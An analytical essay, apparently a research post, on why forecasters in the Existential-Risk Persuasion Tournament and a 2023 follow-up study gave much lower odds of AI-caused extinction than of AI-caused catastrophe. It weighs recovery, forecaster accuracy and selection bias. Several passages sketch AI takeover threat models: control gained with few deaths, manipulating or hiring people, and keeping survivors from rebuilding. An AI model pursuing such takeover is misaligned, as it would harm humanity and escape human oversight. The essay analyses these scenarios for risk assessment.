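The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objected to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that an AI might not need to kill many people to take control. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01% of the population, and the tournament's threshold for catastrophe was nearly 800 times as high. An AI might also manipulate people into not resisting, or hire them with stolen money. Once in control, it could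 cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and that nuclear weapons would be no better at this if humans had lost control. Another answered that a ruler has options an attacker lacks, such as ordering part of the population to kill the rest. This weakens the arguments about logistics and resistance, since nobody would be left to organise a defence. It also makes the ratio harder to interpret, because an AI with unlimited time might wait until after 2100 to kill everyone.

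*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the most uncompromising case that an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone. Developers train an AI until it behaves as they want rather than writing its goals by hand, so it may end up with strange goals that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for almost all such goals, keeping humans alive would not be the best option. People use land and energy that the AI could put to other purposes, and they might build a rival superintelligence. An AI much cleverer than its opponents would also avoid a fight it might lose, so a long war with survivors on both sides is unlikely. It would not have to hunt for the last few thousand people, because its expanding industry could eventually make the planet too hot for them.

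If they are right, the ratio should be close to 100% for disasters caused by a superintelligence with goals of its own. The ratio for all AI disasters could be much lower, because an AI-assisted plague or an accidental nuclear war would usually leave survivors. Someone who accepted the whole argument but thought disasters like these made up half of all AI catastrophes would have a ratio of about 50%. A forecaster with a ratio of 18% would have to think that superintelligence would cause only a small share of AI catastrophes, or doubt that it would kill everyone.

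An AI that took control might have reasons to keep people alive. If it controlled the resources of the solar system, it could sustain humanity with a tiny fraction of them, so even slight concern for people might be enough. It might also have made promises to human allies, or want to keep people for study or possible future trade. One XPT team thought AIs would be more likely to control humans than destroy them, because humans could be a resource. But slight concern would have to be for people living tolerable lives, and not for something that resembles them and takes fewer resources to sustain. Humans care somewhat about other species and have still driven many to extinction.

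Sparing people does not necessarily lower the ratio much. Let *s* be the chance that an AI which has taken over leaves at least 5,000 people alive, and *v* the chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity during the takeover. If an AI that does not spare people always kills them by 2100, and takeover is the only kind of AI disaster, then

ratio = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *s* + *sv*)

If an AI spares people half the time and every takeover is violent enough to count as a catastrophe, the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is 50%. If only one in ten of the takeovers with survivors is that violent, the ratio is 91%, because the other nine don't count as catastrophes. To reach the superforecasters' 18%, the AI would have to spare people 82% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second. So forecasters who expected a mostly bloodless takeover would give a ratio this low only if they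 were almost certain the AI would spare people.

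## What the gap can and cannot say about recovery

If an AI killed a billion people within a year and everyone else survived, the event would count as a catastrophe in the XPT but not as an extinction. Neither question asked about recovery, so a forecaster who expected the survivors to rebuild within a century and one who expected them never to rebuild could give identical answers.

### What could happen to the survivors

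Catastrophe without extinction covers at least four outcomes. Civilisation might recover. A small remnant might survive indefinitely without rebuilding cities or industry. People might live under the rule of an AI they could not remove. Or the population might still be above 5,000 in 2100 but die out later.

A low ratio of extinction to catastrophe is compatible with all of these outcomes. Four forecasters could each give the superforecasters' medians of 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, but each assign the remaining 1.75 percentage points to a different outcome. All four would have a ratio of 18%, but only one would expect humanity to regain its long-term prospects after a typical AI catastrophe.

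Let *r* be the chance that humanity recovers from a catastrophe that leaves survivors, where recovery means regaining both its civilisation and control over its own affairs. The chance of a permanent loss is then

P(permanent loss) = P(extinction) + (1 − *r*) × P(catastrophe without extinction)

| Chance of recovery | Permanent loss by superforecasters' medians | Permanent loss by AI experts' medians |
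|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 11.1% |

The tournament's figures do not support any row of the table over the others. The table leaves out an AI takeover in which few people die, and it counts humanity as lost if the population falls below 5,000, even if it later recovers.

A disaster that leaves survivors can still destroy humanity's long-term potential if they never recover. People can easily assume recovery without realizing it. For example, a reader of a later summary by the Forecasting Research Institute commented that nobody had yet developed an existentially deadly technology. The reader excluded nuclear war and engineered pandemics because they would probably leave survivors.

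### Extinction after 2100

The XPT's follow-up survey provides a rough check on how much of the gap could be delayed extinction. Hadshar reports that respondents estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200 under two separate assumptions, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that "transformative AI" does. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak.

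| Assumption | Superforecasters: by 2100 | Superforecasters: by 2200 | AI experts: by 2100 | AI experts: by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Conditional on AGI by 2070, the experts' median forecast of extinction is only one point higher for 2200 than for 2100. Their tournament medians leave nine points for catastrophe without extinction. Even if AGI by 2070 were certain and every extinction between 2100 and 2200 resulted from a decline that AI started before 2100, delayed extinction would account for only about one of those nine points, or two if the condition were transformative AI instead of AGI. Most of the experts' gap therefore seems to consist of outcomes in which people are still alive in 2200.

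The superforecasters' forecasts are harder to interpret. Their extra two points would be enough to account for their whole gap of 1.75 points if they had been sure of AGI by 2070, but a consistent forecaster with their medians could give it a probability of at most 22.5%. Multiplying two points by 22.5% gives 0.45 points, about a quarter of the gap.

Even that probably overstates it, because many of the later extinctions would come from new disasters. If AGI arrived in 2050 and the yearly risk of extinction then stayed constant, a 1% risk by 2100 would grow to about 3% by 2200. The superforecasters' answers fit this pattern even if no group of survivors gradually dies out after a catastrophe.

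This is a rough check. Only 78 superforecasters and 23 experts answered. The survey covered extinction from any cause, so a nuclear war that killed everyone in 2150 would count. The answers also exclude AI catastrophes in worlds where AGI comes after 2070 or never, and those catastrophes include many of the AI-assisted wars and plagues that the XPT teams described.

### A study that counted permanent collapse

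In its next project on AI risk, the institute came closer to asking about recovery. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week study in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT and written good rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. The organisers expected them to put the probability above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

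The participants read background material, debated online and in video calls, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their forecasts closer together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse counts as unrecoverable if the human population stays below one million, or world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.

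| Outcome after an AI disaster | XPT, by 2100 | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recovers | Catastrophe only | Not counted |
| 500,000 people survive and never rebuild | Catastrophe only | Existential catastrophe |
| Billions live under AI rule in a large economy | Catastrophe only, if more than 10% die within five years | Not counted |
| Fewer than a million people remain in 2100 and die out by 2150 | Catastrophe only, if more than 5,000 remain in 2100 | Existential catastrophe |

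The last row relies on how one sceptic read the definition. This person had at first focused too much on the "million years", then realised that a disaster could count if it made extinction nearly certain, even in 2120 or 2220. That was one reason for raising a forecast of 0.1%. The others were the fears of people who had helped to develop AI, and risks nobody had thought of.

The sceptic later lowered the forecast from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly after looking more closely at the limit on output. To meet the definition, world output would have to fall by about 99%, which the sceptic took to mean that at least 85% of humanity would die. But 15% of the 2022 population is 1.2 billion people, who could each produce a little over $800 a year without exceeding the limit. The definition therefore includes a permanent world of a billion poor farmers as well as one of a few bands of hunter-gatherers.

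The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group, so the sceptics' highest forecast was close to the concerned group's lowest.

### The death of 60% of humanity

The same participants also estimated the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. Dividing the existential catastrophe medians by these gives 12% for the sceptics and 63% for the concerned.

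Rosenberg and colleagues describe the 60% question as one about AI causing the deaths, and the wording in their appendix is "AI causes at least 60% of humans to die". If the question had covered every cause of death, nuclear wars and plagues unrelated to AI would have raised the denominator, and these quotients would mean little. The test of causation was broad, however. For the main question, more than 80% of a panel of researchers had to believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

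One sceptic, given the alias Blake in the study, quoted the same test when forecasting the 60% question. Blake expected AI to be so widespread that almost any disaster on that scale, short of an asteroid impact, would involve it. Blake's forecast was 1.5% for the 60% question and about 0.2% for existential catastrophe, a quotient of 13%, which is close to the sceptics' 12%. This is a rare case in which both forecasts are known to come from the same person.

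The quotients are not quite conditional probabilities, because an existential catastrophe would not have to kill 60% of people in any five-year period. A population that fell at a steady rate from 8 billion at the end of 2022 to a million at the end of 2100 would lose about 44% every five years. A slow economic collapse could involve much smaller losses in each period. The effect is probably small, because few participants are likely to have had such gradual declines in mind.

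The sceptics' medians imply that about 88% of AI disasters that killed most of humanity would end in neither extinction nor unrecoverable collapse (100% minus their 12%). The concerned participants' medians imply 37%. These are the nearest figures in either study to a forecast of recovery, but the standard for recovery is very low. A society that passed both limits once in a million years would not count as an unrecoverable collapse, and neither would billions of survivors under the permanent control of an AI.

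The sceptics' written arguments show that some expected recovery in the ordinary sense. Rosenberg and colleagues list several futures that sceptics tended to give more weight than the concerned participants did. In one, AI causes a major collapse of civilisation through mass deaths, war or economic disaster, but humanity recovers and then either controls AI or does not develop it. The study does not report how likely the sceptics thought this was.

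The concerned participants' high quotient fits an argument from one of them, identified by the alias Riley. Riley thought that an AI system misaligned enough to kill 60% of people on its own initiative would very likely not care about sparing the remaining 40%. In Riley's view, it would want their energy and materials, and even weak resistance from them would be a nuisance. This argument applies to an AI acting for itself, and much less to a pathogen that somebody designed with the help of AI.

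The difference between the two groups' quotients is much larger than the difference between the XPT groups' ratios for 2100. In the XPT, the experts' ratio of extinction to catastrophe was 1.4 times the superforecasters'. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants' quotient was 5.2 times the sceptics'. Their existential catastrophe medians differed by a factor of 167, which splits into a factor of 32 for the deaths of 60% of humanity and 5.2 for what follows:

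20 / 0.12 = (32 / 1) × (0.625 / 0.12)

On a logarithmic scale, the forecasts of mass death account for about two thirds of the disagreement and the quotients for the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly conclude that the dispute is about more than whether a very small number of people would survive an AI catastrophe.

The way the organisers chose the groups probably exaggerates the difference in quotients. They picked sceptics with low extinction forecasts and concerned participants they expected to give high forecasts of existential catastrophe. Among people who agree about the chance of mass death, this selection favours sceptics who expect many survivors and concerned participants who expect few. The quotients of 12% and 63% are therefore a poor guide to what superforecasters and AI experts in general believed. They also cannot replace the XPT's 18% and 25%, because the 2023 study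 used a much larger disaster as its starting point and counted permanent collapse together with extinction.

Other answers from the same people support this. In a survey at the end of the project, they gave probabilities by 2100 for several outcomes that could not overlap. The survey divided AI extinction into three types: people using AI to cause it, AI causing it intentionally, and AI causing it by accident or as a side effect. The sceptics' medians for these add up to about 0.06%, and the concerned participants' to 15.5%. The sceptics' median for a fall in population to below half its 2023 level without extinction was 1%, and the concerned participants' was 5%.

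On these figures, extinction makes up about 6% of the total probability sceptics gave to disasters that at least halve the population, and 76% of the total for concerned participants. Adding medians is a rough method, but that can't explain such a large difference.

### Living under AI

The sceptics of extinction gave higher median probabilities than the concerned participants to futures in which most people survive but AI makes life bad. In the survey, both groups also considered futures in which at least half the population survives but people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.) The sceptics gave a median of 4% to this happening because people use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a global surveillance state, while the concerned participants gave it 2%. For the same outcome caused by misaligned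 AI, accidents or side effects, the sceptics' median was 2.5% and the concerned participants' was 1%.

The sceptics therefore thought a miserable future with most people alive was far more likely than extinction. They also gave it a higher probability than the concerned participants did. These outcomes don't require mass death, and the XPT's catastrophe question would count them only if more than a tenth of humanity also died within five years, so most of their probability may lie outside the gap between the two XPT forecasts.

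Some concerned participants considered that people might survive an AI takeover. One lowered a forecast of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes control but people do not die out immediately. The AI might need time to use up the Earth's resources, or might preserve humans to trade with distant aliens. This person tentatively gave 10% to a takeover without extinction. Another concerned participant thought an AI might find a use for people for a while, then stop providing for them once they became obsolete. In that case, some people could still be alive in 2100 after a catastrophe, but humanity could be extinct by 2200.

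The sceptics had their own reasons to expect slow disasters. Blake argued that an AI that never dies would not need to hurry and could sterilise humanity gradually. A moderator objected that the expanding universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and that humans might build a rival AI if the first one left them alone. Another sceptic answered that an AI in a hurry should leave Earth at once, since nearly all resources are elsewhere.

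### The next thousand years

Participants then estimated, for each of three periods, the probability that at least one of the survey's bad outcomes would happen. These outcomes were the three types of extinction, the halving of the population, and the two futures of very low wellbeing.

| At least one severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
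| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The last row implies a 30% chance of severe harm over a thousand years for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. (The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, rather than 30%, because medians need not be consistent with one another.) The groups disagree much less over a thousand years than over the 77 years to 2100, mainly because the sceptics expect the harm to come later. Their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was also later, at 2450 compared with 2045 for the concerned participants. Three sceptics answered "never".

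Some of the sceptics' low extinction forecasts for 2100 may therefore reflect a belief about timing. One of them said in a call that an AI capable of killing everyone would take a long time to develop, then to become misaligned, and then to kill everyone, and that the risk would look substantially different in the twenty-second century or later. But the 30% includes futures in which most people survive unhappily, and a halving of the population in 2150 would count even if humanity had fully recovered by 2200, so it is not a forecast of eventual extinction.

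### Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

Writers on existential risk have mostly been optimistic about recovery. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that civilisation is hard to destroy everywhere at once. European civilisation survived the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people. If civilisation did collapse worldwide, he thinks people could probably rebuild it, since it has arisen independently several times. Survivors would also have advantages that the first farmers lacked: domesticated plants and animals, books, tools, and ruined cities full of metal, which is much easier to rework than to smelt from ore.

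Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* (2020) examines whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out before they could recover. She considered disasters that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of humanity, with the more severe ones also damaging infrastructure and the climate. In each case, she thought the survivors were unlikely to die out within decades. Stores of food and other goods that had supplied billions would last a much smaller population for some time, giving people a chance to relearn how to farm.

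Her worst case leaves about 800,000 people, 160 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. It does not cover the lowest part of the range between the tournament's two questions, where only 10,000 people might survive, in scattered groups. Surviving for a few decades is also much less than recovering.

Industry may be harder to rebuild than farming. Several societies developed agriculture independently, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so there is little evidence of how likely a second one would be. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks recovery is likely but worries that people are using up the most accessible coal, which a second industrial revolution might need. Ord is less troubled by this, because abandoned mines and stockpiles would give survivors easier access to coal than people had in the eighteenth century. Both could be right at different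 dates, because Ord's argument gets weaker the longer people burn accessible coal before a collapse.

### If the AI is still there

Nearly all of these arguments depend on the disaster ending. A pandemic runs out of people to infect, and the soot from a nuclear war eventually falls out of the atmosphere. The arguments therefore apply well to the accidental pathogens and unintended nuclear wars in the XPT teams' scenarios, where AI helps to start the disaster but doesn't prolong it. Someone who expected most AI catastrophes to be like this could reasonably forecast both a low ratio of extinction to catastrophe and a high chance of recovery.

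An AI that stays in power would weaken some of the arguments for recovery more than others. The stored food that Rodriguez cites and the scrap metal that Ord cites would help only if survivors could reach them, and an AI might guard the cities or use the materials itself. Ord's point that civilisation arose several times assumes that people have enough land and a climate in which they can farm. They could still have both if the AI left large parts of the planet alone, but not if it covered the planet with industry or let it overheat. The argument weakened least is that people live in many isolated places, so one group could fail without the others failing too, but this supports survival much more than recovery.

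One of the main reasons to expect survivors is also a reason to doubt that they would recover. Some XPT teams thought an AI would ignore remote people because they posed no threat to it. A village in the highlands of New Guinea might be safe for centuries, but a growing state that reopened mines and began to make computers would be a possible rival. The AI could leave people alone while they stayed poor and stop them whenever they began to rebuild. The survivors would then never recover, but if more than 5,000 were alive in 2100, the outcome would not count as extinction in the XPT.

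RAND's researchers noted that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep its power stations and data centres running without human maintenance. If it could not, it might kill most of humanity and then fail, and the arguments for recovery would apply again. But a civilisation that recovered its old abilities could eventually build such a system again and risk another disaster.

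## Which group's ratio deserves more weight

For 2100, the superforecasters' ratio of 18% and the AI experts' 25% are so close that choosing between them hardly matters. It matters more whether to favor the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, because the superforecasters among them had a ratio of only about 5%. That ratio would make an AI catastrophe roughly as survivable as the tournament's nuclear experts thought a nuclear catastrophe would be. The evidence about who forecast well mostly concerns how likely disasters are and how fast AI improves, so it gives little reason to trust any group's view of how many people would survive.

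### The best predictors of other people's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring rewarded participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of scorers, who were 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% |
| Top superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
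| Top superforecasters: ratio | 10% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Top AI experts: catastrophe | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% |
| Top AI experts: extinction | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| Top AI experts: ratio | 1% | 16% | 8% |

For 2100, the top superforecasters' median forecast is only 15% below that of all superforecasters for AI catastrophe, but 77% below it for AI extinction. Subtracting the extinction median from the catastrophe median leaves 1.73 percentage points for a catastrophe short of extinction, almost the same as the 1.75 for all superforecasters. The top superforecasters therefore differed from the whole group almost entirely about extinction. The top experts' median was lower on both questions, at a quarter of the median for all experts on catastrophe and a twelfth on extinction.

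These people may have been better forecasters. Predicting what thoughtful people will conclude requires some understanding of their reasons, and Hadshar cites evidence that people who do this well also tend to make more accurate short-run forecasts. Within each group, people with higher scores tended to give lower forecasts of catastrophe and extinction, so the pattern is not simply a result of superforecasters outscoring experts.

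But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so some of them may have scored well because they knew their colleagues' opinions, which would not make them better judges of AI.

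Familiarity doesn't easily explain why the top superforecasters gave lower forecasts than other superforecasters, who belonged to the same community. Another possible explanation is that people assumed others thought as they did. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-run forecasts, which would have lowered their scores whether or not AI is dangerous. If the organisers measured errors in percentage points, overestimates could also have lowered scores much more than underestimates. A guess of 0.01% for the superforecasters' median extinction forecast would have missed by 0.37 percentage points, and a guess of 20% by almost 20.

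The five top experts are too few to support any conclusion. With five people, each median is one person's answer. Even if the score had nothing to do with their views, they could easily have had a low catastrophe median by chance. For example, if eight of the 30 AI experts had answered 3% or less, a random five would have a median that low about one time in ten. The top experts' ratio also falls from 16% for 2050 to 8% for 2100, while the ratio rises in both full groups. This difference is probably noise.

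The 16 superforecasters are harder to dismiss. Their ratio of 5% is a reason to think the full group's 18% may be too high, but not a strong one without better evidence that reciprocal scoring identifies people who are right about distant events.

### The 2025 accuracy check

In 2025 the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which summarises its analysis of 38 of the tournament's short-run questions. These questions covered AI progress, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, and had resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's shorter announcement. The institute scored each participant's forecasts against the outcomes, compared the groups, and looked for a link between accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk.

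Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a forecaster can do well on those by expecting little change. Practice on such questions is poor preparation for judging an unprecedented disaster.

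The Forecasting Research Institute also divided participants into four equal groups by short-run accuracy and compared their median forecasts of risk by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero. This weakens the case for giving more weight to the top reciprocal scorers' ratio. If they gave low forecasts because they were better forecasters in general, the participants with the best short-run accuracy should probably have given low forecasts too.

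On AI, the experts did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on four measures of progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
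| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On average, the experts gave the outcomes 2.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply the experts' advantage on each and find the full set 65 times as likely under their forecasts. But the unexpectedly rapid improvement of large language models probably explains most of each outcome, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than the 65-fold figure suggests.

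The experts may also have expected faster change in general, without understanding AI better. They were further off than the superforecasters on two climate technologies that improved slowly. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Different experts presumably answered the AI questions, so this is only weak evidence.

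None of the 38 questions tested how many people would survive an AI disaster. Someone could correctly predict that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics and still be badly wrong about whether it could reach people on remote islands. Faster progress is a reason to raise the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast, and perhaps to expect more powerful AI by any given date. But it doesn't show what share of catastrophes would end in extinction.

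Knowledge of AI may not be the most useful knowledge for estimating that share. A commenter on Hadshar's post argued that extinction by a rogue AI would involve a war or struggle of some kind, so forecasting it is partly a geopolitical problem. On this view, AI researchers are worth listening to about what the next model will do, but they have no special insight into weapons or the collapse of supply chains. The argument is stronger for the ratio than for the chance of catastrophe, because survival depends heavily on things like weapons and supply chains. It is weaker for a superintelligence with weapons nobody has invented yet, since experience of human wars would be a poor guide to that. Superforecasters also built their records on short-run questions, none of which involved the near-destruction of humanity.

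### Objections to the participants

Critics have raised three main objections about the participants: many experts had links to effective altruism, the organisers showed participants earlier estimates of AI risk, and some participants put in little effort. Each of these factors could have changed the general level of the forecasts, with or without changing the ratio of extinction forecasts to catastrophe forecasts.

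**Selection.** Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The experts who had attended one may have been more worried about AI than others in their fields. A comment on the forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* argues that people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasting it. If recruitment favoured people who thought every kind of AI disaster twice as likely, both medians would double and the ratio would stay the same. But effective altruists often consider extinction much worse than a disaster with survivors, because it also prevents all future generations from existing. If recruitment favoured people who specifically feared a superintelligence that would kill everyone, the ratio would rise.

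Judging by the medians for 2100, any such effect on the ratio was small, since the two groups disagreed far more about catastrophe than about the ratio. Their ratios were much further apart for 2050, so selection could have mattered more there. The same experts also had more relevant experience. According to the tournament's full report, 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The bias is hard to separate from the knowledge because both come from the same work.

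Another commenter on Hadshar's post noticed that the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results: four of 5%, one of 10%, one of 0.05%, and a range of 0 to 10%. People asked for an unfamiliar number tend to anchor on one they have just seen, and the experts' median extinction forecast of 3% is not far from 5%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is much further away, so either the list influenced them less or they would have gone even lower without it.

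Of the problems raised, anchoring is the most likely to have distorted the ratio. The list included Toby Ord's and Joe Carlsmith's estimates of existential catastrophe, which is closer to the tournament's extinction question than to its catastrophe question. Suppose an expert would have answered 12% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, but raised the extinction answer to 3% after seeing the list. That expert's ratio would triple, from about 8% to 25%. If enough experts near the middle of the group did this, the AI experts' ratio of 25% could be much too high.

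The same list may have led other forecasters to give lower numbers. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that many people had treated Ord's 10% as the extreme and did not want to go above it. Such caution would hardly affect the published ratio, which is based on medians. If an expert who believed 30% answered 10%, the answer would still be above the experts' median of 3%, so the median would not move. The mean would fall, however, and so would any ratio based on means.

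Some participants were unimpressed by their teammates. One recalled that somebody had estimated the number of future humans at below 100. Another, who had apparently been counted as a superforecaster without being one, said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion and that one member believed humanity could not end unless God decided it should. A third participant replied that most of the best discussions had come in the later stages.

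Astral Codex Ten quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. He thought the debate was spread too thinly, because the organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more. He would rather have discussed a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. According to the full report, the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories.

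A few absurd answers would barely affect a median, but careless answers could still change the ratio if enough of them were low. Suppose a tenth of a group entered zero for everything. The group's median would then fall at about the 44th percentile of the careful forecasters' answers, instead of the 50th. The extinction forecasts ranged over many orders of magnitude and were probably more spread out than the catastrophe forecasts, so this shift would lower the extinction median by a larger proportion. The ratio would fall for reasons unrelated to anyone's view on whether a catastrophe would leave survivors. Careless high answers would have the opposite effect.

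About half of all the experts dropped out, yet the catastrophe median includes 30 of the 32 AI experts recruited, so it almost certainly includes people who missed much of the debate.

The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, published two anonymous reviews of the working paper in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. It later asked the AI model Claude to compare the reviewers' suggestions with the 2025 journal article. The resulting document, *Deep Analysis*, is unverified, so its account of the reviews is provisional. It lists concerns about anchoring on the earlier forecasts, bias from dropouts, confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty, and the method of combining forecasts. It finds that the article adds no new analysis of dropouts and still uses medians. If that is correct, the article does not resolve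 the statistical problem that matters most for the ratio, that the two medians may come from different people.

### How the forecasts have aged

The superforecasters' view of AI began to look dated within a year. They had expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while the experts' median was $65 million. In 2023, a leak reported by Astral Codex Ten put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. According to McCluskey, many superforecasters had suspected in 2022 that recent progress was the sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

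GPT-4 does not seem to have changed the XPT forecasters' minds about the risk. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute went back to a few of them in May 2023 and found that they had mostly kept their views. This may refer to the institute's 2023 study, in which the sceptics, most of them XPT superforecasters, hardly changed their forecasts. The organisers had chosen these sceptics for their low forecasts, so their steadiness is weak evidence about the other superforecasters and no evidence about the experts.

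Scott Alexander updated the figures in a different way on Astral Codex Ten, using the Metaculus estimate for AI catastrophe, which rose from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. If the superforecasters' catastrophe forecast rose by the same factor, it would go from 2.13% to about 5%. If the ratio of extinction to catastrophe stayed at 18%, their extinction forecast would become 0.9%. Alexander doubted that they would raise their forecasts this much, because the main news since 2022 was that AGI might come sooner, and most participants had already expected it by 2100.

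Neither full group appears to have answered both questions again. The 2023 study used different thresholds and had only 22 participants, so nobody knows what the XPT's superforecasters or AI experts would now forecast on the two questions, or whether the ratio between their two forecasts would be higher or lower.

More recent evidence does not show that forecasters always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results on five benchmarks with median forecasts from a separate survey, whose participants knew much more about modern AI when they made their predictions than anyone did in 2022.

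| Benchmark | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were too low for cybersecurity and computer use, too high for fixing software, and almost exactly right for the other two. People seem to have become better at predicting AI, at least over one year, once they had seen what large language models could do. The XPT participants' large errors may therefore be due as much to when they made their forecasts as to who they were.

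In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy on its benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. A group of such models could answer the XPT's two questions cheaply and often, but their record, like the superforecasters', would come from questions that resolve long before 2100.

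Faster AI progress has probably made the superforecasters' 2050 ratio more out of date than their 2100 ratio. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while the experts gave 9%. If the superforecasters now expected the AI they had associated with the second half of the century to arrive by the 2030s, their 2050 ratio of 4% should rise towards the 25% implied by their forecasts for 2051 to 2100. Their 2100 ratio of 18% should rise less, because it already includes those later decades.
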